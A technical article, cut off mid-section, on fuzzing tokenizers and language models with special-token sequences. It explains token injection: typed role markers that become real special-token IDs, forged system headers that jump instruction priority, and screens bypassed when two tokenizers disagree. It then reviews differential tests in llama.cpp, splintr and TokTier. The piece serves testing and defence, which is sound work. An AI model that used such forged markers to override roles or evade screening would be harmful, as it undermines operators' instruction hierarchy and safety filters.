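# Fuzzing Tokenizers and Language Models with Special-Token Sequences

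## Special tokens, and what it means to fuzz them

A large language model continues a sequence of numbers called token IDs. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into token IDs and turns the model's output back into text. Most token IDs stand for words or fragments of words, but some mark structure, such as the start of a document, the beginning of a user's turn, or the place where an image belongs. These structural tokens are called special tokens or control tokens, and developers do not intend ordinary users to type them.

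Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating many unusual inputs and using a fixed rule to decide whether each output counts as a failure. Fuzzing special tokens means stringing markers together in orders that no normal conversation contains, feeding the result to a tokenizer, a server or a model, and watching for wrong token IDs, garbled output, forged instructions that the model follows, or a crashed process. Some software testers do this to check that two programs give the same results, while security researchers use it to study token injection, in which text supplied as data is converted into real special-token IDs.

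### From a chat message to a list of numbers

Suppose somebody types a greeting into a chat application that runs Llama 3, a family of openly downloadable models that Meta released in 2024. The application stores the greeting as a record with two fields, a role ("user") and the content. The model cannot read this record because, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, like any other causal language model. A chat template is the rule that converts the record into such a sequence. It wraps each message in role markers, which are special tokens that indicate whose turn follows.

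Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* gives the template for this family. The prompt starts with a start-of-text marker, followed by a header that consists of the word "user" between an opening and a closing marker. The greeting is next, followed by an end-of-turn marker. The template ends with an assistant header with nothing after it, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. If the application omits this last header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

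In Hugging Face's software, the template's result is still a string that contains the markers as text. The tokenizer scans this string for added tokens, which are entries appended to the trained vocabulary and matched as whole strings before ordinary splitting. Most special tokens are added this way. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page lists settings that make an added token match only as a separate word, or strip the white space to its left or right. The text between matches is then split in the ordinary way. For Llama 3, a pattern cuts it into word-like pieces, and byte-pair encoding starts from the single bytes of each piece and merges neighbours, in an order fixed during training, into fragments that each have a number.

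The model uses each token ID to pick one row from a table of embeddings, which are lists of values learned in training, and the network computes on those rows. In *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, NVIDIA concludes that an operator who logs only the input and output text may not see that the model received something else. NVIDIA is mainly worried about an intruder who edits the tokenizer's files, which is a different threat from a user who types strange things, but text logs can miss what the model received in either case. Once a marker has become a token ID, nothing in the ID shows whether the template or the user supplied it.

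None of this is standard across models. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, whose chat templates use different markers even though both models come from the same base model. A tester therefore needs a new list of markers for each model family (one developer's models that share a line of tokenizers and chat templates), and sometimes for a single fine-tuned model.

### What the markers do

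The oldest kind of special token marks the boundaries of a text. During training, developers often pack several unrelated documents into one long sequence, and Alibaba's Qwen team inserts an end-of-document marker after each one. This trains the model on many examples in which the text after the marker is unrelated to the text before it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama 3 lists start-of-text and end-of-text tokens for the same purpose, and a separate token for the end of a turn.

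Role markers matter more to an attacker because some roles take priority over others. OpenAI's documentation of the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models lists the order of priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A user who could forge a system header would move from third place to first if the model treated the header as real. The format also has a marker for channels, which separate the final answer from the model's working notes, so a marker can also affect which text the user sees. OpenAI warns developers that the notes do not meet the safety standards of the answer.

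Tool-call markers affect both the model and the software around it. When gpt-oss emits its call token, the server is supposed to stop generating and run a tool. In Meta's Llama 3.1, one token opens a piece of Python code, and another ends the message and signals that the model needs the tool's result to continue. Fill-in-the-middle markers, used for code editors, label the text before a gap, the text after it, and the spot where the model should write the missing part. One answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* also lists the tags around a model's reasoning among the control tokens.

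Placeholder tokens stand in for an image, a video or a sound. For Llama 4, Meta's page of the same name describes software that cuts an image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds patch tokens to the prompt between an opening and a closing marker. Larger images get more patch tokens. The software inserts all these tokens automatically, and Meta lists them only for information. Because nobody is supposed to write them by hand, they are an obvious input to try when fuzzing.

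Llama 3 has 256 slots for special tokens, numbered 128000 to 128255. The documentation of splintr, an open-source tokenizer by Farhan Syah, lists eleven standard special tokens for the whole Llama 3 line. Most of the other slots are reserved. They have no assigned function, but they let developers add a marker later without changing the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 gained its two tool markers this way. A reserved slot has an embedding like any other vocabulary entry, but it may have appeared rarely or never in training, so it may be a glitch token, an entry that the model handles abnormally.

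### One typed string, two readings

Everything above assumes that the markers come from the template. Syah's documentation for splintr has an example of what happens when they come from a user. The user types a Llama 3 header for the system role, followed by a line break and a short sentence. Splintr encodes this string twice, once with the default setting and once in a mode Syah calls "ordinary".

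| Part of the typed text | Default setting | "Ordinary" encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 128006 | 27, 91, 2527, 8932, 851, 91, 29 |
| The word "system" | 9125 | 9125 |
| Marker that closes the header | 128007 | 27, 91, 408, 8932, 851, 91, and the first half of 397 |
| Line break | 198 | the second half of 397 |
| The sentence | four IDs | the same four IDs |

Under the default setting, the opening marker becomes the single ID 128006, the same ID the chat template produces when it opens a real system turn. Under ordinary encoding, the same characters become seven IDs for a bracket, a bar, some word fragments, another bar and another bracket. The closing marker splits in the same way, except that its last bracket and the line break become one ID. Both encodings also begin with the start-of-text token, 128000, which the tokenizer adds under a separate setting. The whole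 input becomes nine IDs under the default setting and twenty under ordinary encoding, although the text looks the same on a screen.

Splintr offers three policies for text like this, and other libraries use one or more of the same three. The tokenizer can match every special token, match none and treat their spellings as plain characters, or accept an allow-list from the caller. With an allow-list, it converts the special tokens on the list and raises an error at any other.

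Matching everything is convenient because a template can render a whole conversation into one string and the tokenizer will find the markers in it. This is the default in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and in splintr for any tokenizer loaded ready-made. It also makes token injection possible. Syah cautions that filtering out the known spellings beforehand does not fully prevent injection, because the literal spelling is not the only thing that maps to the ID.

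If the tokenizer matches no special tokens in its input, text can't produce them, so the calling program must insert the real ones itself as token IDs. One of the PyTorch project's tokenizer wrappers works this way. According to a comment in its code, special tokens in the input are encoded as regular text, so developers should only pass in strings that contain none.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has an empty allow-list by default, so any special token in the text raises an error. The programmers explain in the source code, a copy of which GeneNetwork hosts, that somebody could use such tokens to trick a model into doing something its operators do not want. Such strictness can also block legitimate text. In a thread on Sourcegraph's forum, *Disallowed special token found*, a user of a coding assistant complained that it refused a repository of lessons about language models because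 the lessons contained special tokens. Someone replied that the refusal was deliberate, to guard against prompt injection. Another participant suggested an escaping scheme like the one web pages use for angle brackets.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared the match-everything default with SQL injection in August 2024. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) relays the comparison and adds a test with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, the tokenizer turned a typed assistant marker into the single ID 32001. With split_special_tokens switched on, an option Hugging Face had added to its library in August 2023, it turned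 the same marker into six ordinary IDs.

The option is off by default and is hardly ever turned on in released models. Karpathy's post goes further, proposing that programs never parse special tokens out of strings and add them only through separate code. He guessed, without a count, that about half of the code in circulation had bugs of this sort. Willison thought that Hugging Face's chat-template function should handle the problem correctly, but wanted confirmation. His caution was reasonable, because if a template renders the whole conversation into one string before tokenization, the tokenizer cannot distinguish the markers the user typed from the template's own, and splitting all of them would destroy the template's.

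Databases solved their version of the problem by sending the command and the visitor's data separately. Mistral AI describes a similar approach in *Control Tokens*. In the company's first tokenizer, the instruction markers were plain strings of perhaps three tokens each, and a user could type them and break the template. From the second version on, the markers are token IDs that the template code inserts directly between separately encoded pieces of text. Mistral says users will never inject them because they do not exist as strings. That holds only if everyone uses Mistral's own encoding procedure, because the protection is in the encoding code and anyone can load the vocabulary into different code. Splintr, for example, ships the same vocabularies with the control tokens listed by their spellings, and by default it matches special tokens in whatever text it receives.

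The comparison with SQL has another limit. A database will not execute a quotation mark it receives as data, but seven ordinary IDs that spell out a role marker still closely resemble one, and the model may have learned what such strings usually mean.

### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer needs a generator, the part that produces test inputs. The simplest generator emits random bytes, which is nearly useless against a tokenizer because random bytes almost never spell a special token of a dozen or more characters. A better generator joins special tokens from the vocabulary, perhaps with spaces, line breaks or fragments of ordinary text between them. It can also skip text and emit lists of token IDs.

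A fuzzer also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For a server, the simplest oracle is whether the process is still running. For a tokenizer, one option is a round trip, which converts text to IDs and back and reports a failure if the result differs from the original. This gives false alarms when a tokenizer is supposed to alter its input, for example by tidying white space. Differential testing gives two implementations the same input and treats any disagreement as a possible bug, so the tester doesn't have to define the right answer. splintr's own fuzzer uses this method to compare it with established tokenizers. For a language model given a forged instruction, the oracle is a judgement about whether the model followed it. Researchers usually summarise these judgements as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the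 injected instruction.

Failing inputs found by chance tend to be long and full of irrelevant material. Shrinking reduces such an input to the smallest one that still fails. It removes a piece, runs the test again, keeps the removal if the failure persists, and repeats until nothing more can be removed. This works well with a tokenizer because the same input always gives the same IDs. Shrinking is harder with sampled model output because an input that failed once may pass the next time, so each step needs several runs to distinguish a real change from chance.

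Coverage measures how much of the code, the vocabulary or the space of sequences a campaign has exercised. The space of sequences quickly becomes too large to test exhaustively. Sequences of six drawn from eleven markers, with repeats allowed, give 11⁶, or about 1.8 million possibilities, which a fast tokenizer can process. Using all 256 of Llama 3's special-token slots gives 256⁶, or about 280 trillion, not counting sequences with ordinary text between the tokens.

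So a fuzzer has to sample, either at random or guided by feedback. A random fuzzer draws each input independently of earlier results. It is easy to write, and its runs can be repeated by reusing the random seed. A feedback-guided fuzzer tracks which code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and makes small changes to them. Over many rounds, it can reach code that random inputs would rarely reach. In compiled software, the branches the program takes can guide the search. A neural network runs much the same arithmetic whatever tokens it receives, so branch coverage provides almost no information about its behavior. A guided search against a model needs another signal, such as the probability the model assigns to a particular answer.

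### Where failures occur, and who can reach them

Four layers between the user's input and the model's output can fail, and a fuzzing campaign that does not separate them will produce results that are hard to interpret. In the tokenizer, the typical failure is a wrong ID, as when it encodes a marker typed by the user as a real special token.

The chat template fails by assembling the wrong sequence. Hugging Face describes a common accident in which a developer renders a conversation to text that already includes the start-of-text marker, then passes it to a tokenizer that adds another. The duplicate hurts the model's performance, but the developer may never notice because nothing crashes. Developers can also make a mistake with gpt-oss, which ends a finished answer with a return token. The application has to replace that token with the ordinary end-of-message token before storing the answer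 in the conversation's history.

The serving engine is the software that receives requests and runs the model, such as vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. It also controls when generation stops, and it can get this wrong. In the summer of 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini was using GPT-4 to write code about a tokenizer when the answer switched to a text about obesity. Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, concluded that the model had emitted an end-of-document marker and then begun another document, as its training suggested. A marker in the user's own input had no such effect. Carlini guessed that the service stopped at the end-of-conversation token but had no rule for the end-of-document token. He reported the problem to OpenAI, which told him it was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

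Even when the model receives a correct token sequence, it can still attribute text to the wrong role. "Prompt Injection as Role Confusion", discussed in Willison (2026), argues that today's models do not reliably perceive roles and that, until they do, defences against injection will have to keep blocking new attacks one by one. If that is right, a bug-free tokenizer would solve only part of the problem, because text with no special tokens could still change which role the model attributes it to.

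A tester who can only send text through an API can't see the provider's tokenizer or template. If a typed marker has no effect, the tester can't tell from that alone whether the provider deleted it, the tokenizer split it into ordinary tokens, or the model received the real special token and ignored it. Token counts, which many providers report for billing, help a little. In the OpenAI forum thread *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?*, a participant listed counts for the completion model babbage-002. A typed end-of-text marker counted as one input token and a typed turn-start marker counted as six, so evidently only the first had become a real special token.

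A tester who can submit token IDs directly, either to a server that accepts them or to a local copy of the model, bypasses the tokenizer. The tester then knows exactly which tokens the model received and can try sequences that no typed text would produce. With the model's weights, a tester can also inspect the embeddings to find tokens that were barely trained, read the probability of every possible next token, and compute which change to the input would most increase the probability of a chosen output. More access makes failures easier to find and explain, but it also makes the test less representative of what an outsider could do. A sequence of IDs that makes a model fail on a researcher's machine may be impossible to produce through a text box.

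## Comparing one tokenizer implementation with another

Developers train a model with one tokenizer implementation, but the people who run it often use another. Programmers rewrite tokenizers to make them faster or to use them in software written in a different language. A rewrite is correct only if it gives the same IDs as the original for every string. Nobody can try every string, so testers rely on differential testing, which takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model.

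Two open test programs build their strings from special tokens. One belongs to llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and the other to splintr. Every count in this section comes from developers testing their own tokenizer or a competitor's.

### llama.cpp's test script

The random tokenizer test in llama.cpp compares the program's own tokenizer with Hugging Face's, which the code names "Groundtruth". It works through 26 tokenizers, among them those of Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon. For each test string, the script does the following:

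1. It encodes the string with Hugging Face's tokenizer and then with llama.cpp's, and compares the two lists of IDs.
2. It decodes Hugging Face's list with both tokenizers and compares the two texts.

Both decoders receive the same IDs, so a mistake in llama.cpp's encoding doesn't show up a second time as a decoding error. Both tokenizers match every special token they find in the text.

For encoding, any difference counts as a failure. The decoding rule is looser. llama.cpp's text passes if it matches Hugging Face's text, or if it matches the original string after the script removes the automatic start and end markers. So where Hugging Face's decoder alters the text, llama.cpp passes whether it makes the same alteration or restores the original.

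When the ID lists differ, the script logs the position of the first mismatch, with two IDs before it and five after. It logs at most ten encoding errors and ten decoding errors for each generator, so there may be more failures than the log shows. The developers have also disabled the line that would have stopped the script with an error, so somebody has to read the log to learn that anything failed.

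Most of the generators produce ordinary text, such as pairs of characters with spaces around them or single Unicode characters. One feeds in every vocabulary entry except the special tokens, which it blanks out when it builds its list. Two other generators cover the special tokens.

The more methodical of the two generators tests each special or added token with different whitespace and letters around it. It puts one of eight whitespace strings on each side of the token, in all 64 combinations: the empty string, one space, two spaces, one line break, a Windows line break, two line breaks, one tab or two tabs. Each combination is tested alone, with the letter "a" in front, with the letter "z" behind, and with both letters. That makes 256 strings per token, or 65,536 for a vocabulary with 256 such tokens, like Llama 3's. The strings are so short that a failing one hardly needs shrinking. But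 each string contains only one special token, so this generator can't find bugs that appear only when two special tokens are adjacent.

The other generator makes a pool of all the special tokens, all the added tokens and nine separators. It draws 500 items from the pool, with repeats allowed, and joins them into one string. The separators are a space, a line break, a tab, a hyphen, an exclamation mark, the word "one", the digit 1, and the start and end markers of the Llama 2 vocabulary. By default, the generator does this 100 times, with random seeds from 0 to 99.

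The density of markers depends on the vocabulary. For Llama 3, the pool has 265 items, so an average string contains only about 17 separators, and nearly every marker is directly next to another. Two of the nine separators are also markers from a different model family, which Llama 3's tokenizer should treat as plain text. For Llama 2, which has three special tokens, the pool has only ten items, seven of which are ordinary text.

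This generator drops repeated start markers from the beginning of a string to avoid many warnings about duplicates. This also excludes the accidental double start marker that Hugging Face warns developers about, but the white-space generator still covers that case because some of its strings begin with the start marker.

In the October 2025 copy of the script, however, the calls to all five random generators are disabled, including the 500-item generator, so the "random" test uses only fixed lists of strings. A developer who wants long sequences of markers has to re-enable the 500-item generator.

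The script also keeps a list of edge cases that the developers found while debugging, with comments that name the model. Three entries for Microsoft's Phi-3 involve special tokens:

- a start marker followed directly by a letter;
- three different markers in a row with nothing between them;
- an end marker with a space on each side.

Two entries for Jina AI's embedding models contain a space followed by a mask token, which stands for a hidden word. The entries for the Falcon models contain no special tokens. One is a quotation mark followed by a backtick, and another is a line break, a vertical tab and two spaces. Falcon's failures therefore came from the ordinary splitting of text and belong in a separate count from failures on special tokens. The list records past failures, and most entries don't indicate whether the bug has been fixed.

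### Tokens that swallow the space beside them

The comments on the Phi-3 end marker and both mask strings point to the same kind of cause, Hugging Face's lstrip and rstrip settings, which strip white space to the left and right of an added token, respectively.

One Jina string consists of the word "one", a space and the mask token. The mask token has lstrip turned on, so Hugging Face's tokenizer extends its match for that token leftwards to include the space, which then gets no ID of its own. A tokenizer that ignores lstrip leaves the space in the ordinary text, where it either adds an ID or changes the last ID of that text. An added ID shifts every later ID by one position.

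If an implementation misses a special token's rstrip setting, it fails to remove the space after the token. In many vocabularies, a word has different IDs with and without a leading space, so the next word gets the wrong ID, even though the decoded text looks normal.

The white-space generator is good at finding this bug because it tries the same token with and without space on each side. If every failing string has white space on the left, the tester knows where to look. A few ordinary conversations would probably not reveal the bug, since a chat template tends to put each marker in the same surroundings.

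The mistake is easy to make because the settings are in configuration files, not the word list, and not every model ships the same files. For example, llama.cpp expected to find the added tokens in a file that didn't exist for Phi-3 or for Llama's older tokenizer. A 2024 change, *Tokenizer SPM fixes for phi-3 and llama-spm*, fixed this by reading two other files.

A stripping token also causes false alarms in a round-trip test. The stripped space gets no ID, so even a correct tokenizer can't restore it.

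### splintr's fuzzer

Farhan Syah's fuzzer for splintr randomly joins a vocabulary's own added and special tokens with no separator. Syah thinks that prose never contains such sequences and that they are where the bugs appear. He says the bugs are usually in the stripping settings, the space that some tokenizers add before a text, and the decoding steps.

As he describes it, though, splintr's fuzzer generates little white space for lstrip and rstrip to remove. If the only white space in its strings is inside some of the added tokens, those settings rarely matter. llama.cpp's white-space generator tests them directly, while splintr's fuzzer is better suited to testing markers that touch, overlap or share their first characters.

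When the two tokenizers disagree, the fuzzer shrinks the string fragment by fragment before printing it, whereas llama.cpp logs a few token IDs from the middle of a long string.

Syah's fuzzer compares OpenAI's vocabularies with tiktoken, and others with Hugging Face's fast tokenizers or its slower ones, which use Google's SentencePiece library. For a separate set of stored test cases, his script first checks that the reference has the vocabulary that splintr ships. For a SentencePiece vocabulary, it compares every entry and its score. Without such a check, a tester could easily mistake a difference between two versions of a vocabulary for a bug.

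In the documentation of version 0.14.0, Syah reports no failures for four vocabularies. The multilingual embedding model BGE-M3 passed all 25,000 checks, Mistral's first two vocabularies passed all 8,056 between them, and DeepSeek V3 passed all 8,000. The fuzzer checks each string in several modes, so the 25,000 checks for BGE-M3 come from only 6,250 strings.

Those runs need model files on the maintainer's own computer, so he does them before a release. A separate test runs automatically whenever somebody pushes a change to the code. It covers 2,000 cases per mode for each of two OpenAI vocabularies, with a fixed random seed.

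A fixed seed produces the same strings on every push unless somebody changes the generator or the vocabulary, although Syah calls these cases "fresh". Reusing the strings is a sensible way to catch regressions, and it makes every failure repeatable, but it won't find old bugs that those strings miss. Using a new seed for each run and logging it would keep failures repeatable and also test new strings.

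The choice of vocabularies further limits the automatic run. OpenAI's two vocabularies have only five and two standard special tokens, so there are few to combine. tiktoken matches these tokens as exact strings, has no stripping settings and doesn't add a leading space, so the tests run on each push can't check two of the three usual places for bugs on Syah's list.

Version 0.19.0 of splintr ships 18 vocabularies, up from eight. Syah still describes it as fuzzed ID for ID against reference tokenizers and refers readers to the project's contributing guide for the method. The release page has no failure counts, so the clean results above apply only to the older version and don't cover the ten vocabularies added since, which include Qwen 3, GLM-4 and Kimi.

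Splintr also differs from the references on purpose in some ways. It adds 54 tokens to every text vocabulary, for chat turns, reasoning and tool calls, with IDs above the model's range. By default, a tokenizer loaded by name converts the text of any of these tokens into its ID, unless the model already has a marker with that name. Syah warns that published models have no embeddings for these IDs and that developers should never send the IDs to those models. A reference tokenizer doesn't have these 54 tokens and would split their text into ordinary pieces. The runs without failures must therefore have left them out, at least in any mode that matches special tokens.

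### Testing on ordinary text instead

Most tokenizer projects test on prose. The *tokie* library from feyninc compares its versions of 74 tokenizers with the originals on one megabyte of enwik8, an extract from the English Wikipedia of 2006. All 74 pass, and the project promises perfect accuracy on its page, where it also warns that the software is at an early stage and may produce "mis-aligned output". Both statements can be true because the extract predates chat templates and tests almost nothing about role markers.

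Zhenyu Zhang and Zhichao Cao at Arizona State University ran far larger tests on their own software, which tokenizes only the new text in a long conversation and must return exactly the IDs that a full encoding would give. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes the system and its tests. A later paper, *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), adds a way to split long texts across processor cores. The project page of the released software (TokTier, 2026) lists the largest count, 57 billion checks. The table shows these results alongside those for splintr and for Gigatoken and fastokens, two fast tokenizers that Zhang and Cao tested for comparison.

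| Software under test | Input | Comparisons | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| splintr 0.14.0 | Special and added tokens joined at random, four vocabularies | 41,056 | 0 |
| tokie | 1 MB of Wikipedia, 74 tokenizers | 74 | 0 |
| TokTier 0.3.0 | 3.8 billion documents, 15 tokenizers | 57.0 billion | 0 |
| Gigatoken 0.9.0 | 3.8 billion web documents, 11 tokenizers | 41.8 billion | 558 |
| Delta Tokenizer | Strings aimed at special tokens and character normalization, six tokenizers | 220,000 | 0 |
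| Delta Tokenizer with one safety check removed | Strings of the same kind, Qwen3 only | 100,000 | 2,115 |
| fastokens 0.1.2 | Growing conversations of coding agents | 279 | 78 |

The 57 billion figure counts about 3.8 billion documents once for each of 15 tokenizers. The package includes summaries for each tokenizer but no results for individual documents, so outsiders can't look up what happened on a given text.

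Even a corpus of this size can lack some special tokens. One of the 15 tokenizers, from a small Qwen 3.5 model, has seven added tokens that appear only in a second configuration file. For a time, TokTier's reference setting split them as ordinary text, although Hugging Face's usual loader gives each a single ID. When the developers corrected this in August 2026, they searched the whole corpus for the affected strings and found none. The correction therefore did not change the earlier results, but the 3.8 billion documents could not have exposed the problem. A generator that tried each added token once would have exposed it, provided that it got its list of tokens from the loader.

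Special tokens may also run through different code than prose does. Delta Tokenizer's fast encoder processes most prose on a fast path that can't handle special tokens, so it sends any text containing one down a slower, more careful path. When Zhang and Cao formatted 610 recorded agent sessions with Qwen3's chat template, all 610 took the slower path.

These results also provide little evidence about the stripping bugs, because the six tokenizers that Zhang and Cao analyse in detail in the TokTier paper have no added tokens that strip white space. A stripping token can absorb a run of spaces of any length, which makes it hard to know where a long text can safely be cut. The released software does not cut texts if the vocabulary contains such a token.

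Testing on real documents finds bugs that generated strings miss. In one of their own tests, Zhang and Cao had built the generator from an older version of Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers and properties to characters. The reference tokenizer used a newer version, and the two versions differed on roughly 9,700 characters. The generator took its characters from the old tables, so it could never produce the ones that would have revealed the error. Sixty million generated checks passed before two hours of testing on web text exposed it. Rare characters also account for all 554 of the differences that the researchers kept from Gigatoken's 558.

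A fuzzer can have the same blind spot if it takes its list of special tokens from the tokenizer under test, because any token missing from that list will also be missing from the test strings. llama.cpp's script avoids this by taking the list from Hugging Face's tokenizer.

The most useful line in the table is the run with a safety check removed, because it shows that the test could detect faults in character normalization, the step in which a tokenizer rewrites some characters into a standard form. Zhang and Cao found no differences in 220,000 strings, but that might only mean that the strings were too easy. They therefore removed their program's safety check on normalization, and their strings then exposed 2,115 differences in 100,000. They report no such control for the handling of special tokens, so it is unclear how hard the strings tested that part.

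### Bugs that depend on what came before

All the generators described so far treat each string as a separate case. But a server repeatedly receives the same conversation, a little longer each time, and some tokenizers save time by reusing earlier results. Their output can then depend on what they processed before.

fastokens does this, and Zhang and Cao traced one of its errors in detail. One request in a coding session ended with a line break and six spaces. The next began its new text with another line break. The reference tokenizer joined the line break, the six spaces and the second line break into a single token. fastokens had already processed the first part, and it kept the first line break as a separate token. The reference produced 9,097 tokens and fastokens 9,098. Every later request in that session had the same error.

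When the researchers gave the same text to fastokens in a fresh process, its output matched the reference in all 20 attempts. A separate check that encoded each of 50 prompts once also found no errors. A round-trip test would also have passed, because both token lists decode to the same characters.

The errors occurred when the benchmark sent raw text. In six runs through the chat interface, the token counts matched. The chat template may have prevented the errors, since it ends each turn with a role marker and ordinary splitting doesn't cross special tokens. However, six runs are few, and equal counts don't guarantee equal IDs. In the TokTier paper, Zhang and Cao describe a widely used tokenizer, which they don't name, that gave the same number of tokens but different IDs for a text if it had already processed a prefix of that text at least 4,096 characters long. The error affected 39 of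 40 sampled sessions, although all tests in fresh processes passed.

To catch such bugs, a fuzzer would have to build a conversation step by step and compare the IDs after each step with the IDs a fresh process produces. Neither llama.cpp's script nor splintr's fuzzer, as Syah describes it, does this.

### When the references disagree

Differential testing saves the tester from defining the right answer, but only if the reference is correct. Gemma, Google's family of open models, has two references, Hugging Face's tokenizer and SentencePiece, and their outputs differ. Gemma's vocabulary has single tokens for runs of spaces of various lengths. According to a note on a code change in llama.cpp, Hugging Face's tokenizer uses the token for 16 spaces even where a longer one would fit, and SentencePiece doesn't. llama.cpp matches SentencePiece, so a test that uses Hugging Face's tokenizer as the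 reference reports the difference as an error.

Whether this difference is an error depends on how the model's training data was tokenized. If Google used SentencePiece to prepare Gemma's training data, as seems likely, then llama.cpp is right and the "Groundtruth" is wrong. But anyone who later fine-tuned Gemma with Hugging Face's software trained it on the other split, so Hugging Face's split may be better for that version of the model.

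Hugging Face's software can also give inconsistent results, as it did for the seven Qwen tokens. A program that reads only the main tokenizer file treats them as text, while the usual loader, which also reads the second file, treats them as single tokens. TokTier now uses the loader as its reference in Python, but at the time of that change its Rust version still followed the main file, so the result depended on which version a developer installed.

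Zhang and Cao settled the case of the unnamed tokenizer by comparing five implementations. This comparison is good evidence if the programmers worked independently, but weaker if several of them copied the same code or read the same incomplete file, because their implementations would then share the mistake.

Two tokenizers can also produce the same IDs when one of them has a bug. Most tokenizers cut the text into pieces before merging, and Zhang and Cao point out that a wrong cut sometimes still leads to the right IDs. This happens when the vocabulary has no token that spans the cut, so the bug appears only in texts with certain characters on either side of the cut. Zhang and Cao therefore compared the cuts as well as the IDs, and found a bug that comparing IDs alone did not reliably reveal. Six characters were enough to trigger it. splintr's stored test cases also compare the cuts.

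### What a mismatch costs

A wrong ID rarely causes a crash, because it is usually still valid and the model just looks up the wrong row in its embedding table. In the splintr documentation, Syah gives the example of a program that applies the wrong splitting algorithm to a Llama vocabulary. The word "sourdough" then breaks into five fragments that would not normally appear together in the model's input. Every ID is in range and no error appears, but a search system built on the output gets worse.

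There is less evidence about how much a misplaced space changes a model's answers. After the 2024 fixes for Phi-3, llama.cpp's server tests began to fail. A commenter on *Tokenizer SPM fixes for phi-3 and llama-spm* suspected that the corrected tokenizer had changed the generated text, which no longer matched the pattern the tests expected. The programmer who made the change soon replied that he had found the problem and was fixing it, so the episode doesn't prove that the new token IDs caused the failures.

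Inconsistent tokenization can also slow responses. Servers store the model's intermediate results for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them when the next request starts with the same IDs. In the agent sessions that Zhang and Cao recorded, these stored results covered 88 to 94 percent of the input tokens, depending on the agent. If one ID near the beginning changes, the server has to recompute everything after it. This happens when two servers use different tokenizers, or when one tokenizer starts producing different IDs for the same text partway through a session, but not when a tokenizer makes the same mistake every time.

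Corrections can also be slow to reach users. The llama.cpp change that fixed most of Gemma's errors also altered how the project converts models into its own file format, so users had to convert their models again to get the fix.

A security check can also be weakened when two tokenizers differ in whether they treat a string as a special token. Suppose a company screens incoming text with one tokenizer and runs the model with another. If the screening tokenizer encodes a typed marker as ordinary text but the model's tokenizer converts it to the special token's ID, the screen lets through a token it was meant to block.

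## What a campaign covers, and what a run without failures shows

The splintr documentation reports no failures in 41,056 checks. How much this should reassure a developer depends on what the checks exercised. Testers can measure coverage by counting the lines of code that ran, the vocabulary entries tried, the special-token sequences tried, or the role changes in a conversation. For the model itself, some researchers count activated neurons. A campaign can score nearly 100% on one of these measures and zero on another.

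### Code and vocabulary entries

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that ran at least once during testing. Branch coverage is stricter because it counts each outcome of each decision. Suppose a tokenizer checks whether an added token has the lstrip setting and, if so, removes the whitespace to its left. One test with a token that has the setting runs every line of that code, but branch coverage stays incomplete until another test includes a token without it.

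Both measures work poorly for special tokens, because the markers are mostly data. A tokenizer typically looks them up in a table, using the same few lines of code for all of them. Testing one marker can therefore produce as much code coverage as testing all 256 of Llama 3's. If an entry is missing from the table, as with the seven Qwen tokens that TokTier's reference setting once split as text, every line may still run, leaving the coverage figure unchanged.

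Vocabulary coverage is the share of vocabulary entries that appear in at least one test. It can reveal untested entries if the list of entries comes from a complete source. Llama 3's 256 special-token slots make up 0.2% of its 128,256 entries, so a fuzzer that tries every special token and nothing else scores 0.2% overall. Reporting special-token coverage separately is more informative. A fuzzer that sends text instead of token IDs may be unable to reach 100%, because some vocabularies contain entries that no text produces.

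### Pairs and triples

Some bugs appear only when particular tokens are next to each other. For example, one entry on llama.cpp's list of edge cases for Phi-3 has three different markers in a row. To measure how thoroughly a campaign looks for such bugs, a tester can count the ordered pairs or triples that occurred in the test strings. A followed by B counts as a different pair from B followed by A, and a token followed by itself also counts.

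For Llama 3, the 500-item generator in llama.cpp's *test tokenizer random* script draws from 256 special tokens and 9 separators. These 265 symbols form 70,225 ordered pairs and about 18.6 million ordered triples. By default, the generator makes 100 strings of 500 symbols. Each string contains 499 adjacent pairs, so the whole run contains 49,900. Even if none repeated, the run would cover only 71% of the possible pairs.

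Random draws do repeat pairs, so the real share is lower. Let N be the number of possible combinations and m the number of positions where one can occur. A given position holds a particular combination with probability 1/N and holds something else with probability 1 − 1/N. The combination is absent from all m positions with probability (1 − 1/N)^m, which is very close to e^(−m/N) when N is large. The run should therefore cover, on average, this share of the combinations:

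1 − e^(−m/N)

For pairs, m/N is 49,900 divided by 70,225, or 0.711, and the expected share is 51%. For triples, each string has 498 positions, m/N is 0.0027, and the expected share is 0.27%. The formula treats the positions as independent, although neighbouring pairs share a symbol. This overlap slightly affects the estimate for a symbol followed by itself but barely changes the total.

These figures apply only if somebody re-enables the generator.

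More random strings raise the expected share, but each one adds less than the one before. The expected share reaches 95% when m is three times N, which takes about 422 strings for pairs and about 112,000 for triples. Seeing every pair takes about 1,650 strings on average, because the last few pairs take a long time to appear.

Coverage depends on the size of the vocabulary. Llama 2's pool has only ten symbols and 100 ordered pairs, so a single string of 500 draws should cover more than 99% of the pairs. A report that two models both passed "100 random strings" would not show how much more thoroughly one had been tested than the other.

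### Covering every pair on purpose

A tester who wants every pair can generate them systematically instead of relying on chance. The simplest method is to write out all 70,225 pairs as separate two-symbol strings.

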